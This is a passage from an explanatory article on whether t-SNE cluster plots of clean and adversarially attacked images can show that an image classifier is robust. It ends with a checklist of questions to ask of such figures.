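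Even a faithful plot of clean features leaves out the attack, as the orderly clean clusters in Valentim and colleagues' undefended networks show.

Adding attacked images to a cluster plot makes it better evidence of robustness only to the extent that the attacks are strong. *Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2020) plots images from several white-box attacks, describes the separation between classes under its defence as almost perfect, and infers that the method balances robustness and ordinary accuracy well. Several attacks are better than one, but they may share a weakness, such as a loss whose gradient vanishes. The attacked points show only where the attacks stopped, so the classes can look well separated either because the network is robust or because the attacks got stuck.

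*Robust Proxy* (2023) presents a clearer class boundary in a t-SNE plot as verification of better robustness, but distances between features can be a poor guide to distances between images. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) found that adversarial examples shifted unusually far in feature space towards the wrong class, although the altered images remained much closer to their originals than to any other image. The adversarial examples also ended up slightly further from the nearest decision boundary than natural images were, at 0.37 on average compared with 0.27. So an attacked point deep inside the wrong cluster may have been pushed well past the boundary, and its position doesn't show how small a change would have been enough to cross it.

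Finally, the plotted images may be unrepresentative. *Beckman Defense* shows only the digits 0 and 1, which look very different. Mao and colleagues did better with their deer plot, because their supplement has the same plot for the other nine classes. Their paper also has a second kind of plot, which shows images from one class that the network mistook for another, such as trucks mistaken for birds. CIFAR-10 has 90 such combinations of true and wrong class, and the paper shows at most four. None of them involves cats and dogs, which are much harder to tell apart than trucks and birds. Robust accuracy, by contrast, counts failures in all 90 combinations.

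### What plots are good for

Plots are useful for finding things to check. A single point of one colour inside another class's cluster may be a mislabelled photograph, which one can check by opening the image. Two clusters that merge may be classes that the network confuses, which a table of its errors would confirm or rule out. With attacked images, colours can show which wrong classes an attack reaches most often. Mao and colleagues' deer plots, for example, show whether most of the deer went to one class or to several.

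Plots can also suggest hypotheses about how an attack works, as they did for Mao and colleagues' triplet loss. *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (2022) measures, without a plot, how close attacked images come to the wrong class. For example, for attacked images of cats that the network mistakes for dogs, it uses all the activations of a hidden layer to find each image's nearest neighbours among the training images of cats and dogs, then computes the share that are cats. Unlike raw distances, this share can be compared across layers of different sizes.

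The results differed between attacks. With attacks that limit the total (L1) or Euclidean (L2) change to an image, the misclassified images often had more neighbours from their true class, even near the last hidden layer. A plot that preserved those neighbourhoods would place misclassified cat images among other cat images, and a reader might think the attacks on them had failed.

### What to ask of a cluster plot

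A few questions help to decide how much a published figure can support:

- *Which images are in the plot, and what attack changed them?* The caption should give the budget, the number of steps and restarts, and the rule for choosing the images. A random sample from every class is much better than a pair of classes or a single example.
- *What do the colours stand for?* If they stand for the predicted class, attacked images can form tidy islands of one colour even when every prediction is wrong. Colouring by true class and marking the errors avoids this.
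- *Did one run of t-SNE place the clean and attacked images together?* With separate runs, the axes have no common meaning, so a cluster in the same corner of both plots is a coincidence. A joint run makes the positions comparable, although the attacked points can also change how t-SNE arranges the clean ones. Comparing the joint plot with one of the clean images alone would reveal this.
- *Do the clusters survive other random starts and perplexities?* Valentim and colleagues repeated their analysis on ten random halves of the test set, but always at a perplexity of 50 and with a starting layout from PCA. Their repeats test whether the choice of images matters, not whether the t-SNE settings do. Agreement between runs isn't proof either. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that some plots change from run to run while others are extremely stable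 even though they overfit noise. A useful control is to shuffle each feature separately across the images and plot the result. If similar islands remain, they don't come from the way the features vary together.
- *Is there a score from the full feature space?* Mao and colleagues classified attacked CIFAR-10 images by their 50 nearest neighbours in that space, and got 47.46% right with adversarial training, 48.85% with logit pairing and 51.74% with the triplet loss. These figures are within two points of the networks' own accuracies under 20-step PGD. They confirm that the features moved with the predictions, but they add little evidence of robustness beyond the accuracies themselves.
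- *What is the robust accuracy under a strong attack?* The figure should appear beside the result of AutoAttack and, for an unusual loss, an adaptive attack. Its attacked points should come from the strongest attack tried, so that the plot and the accuracy describe the same test.
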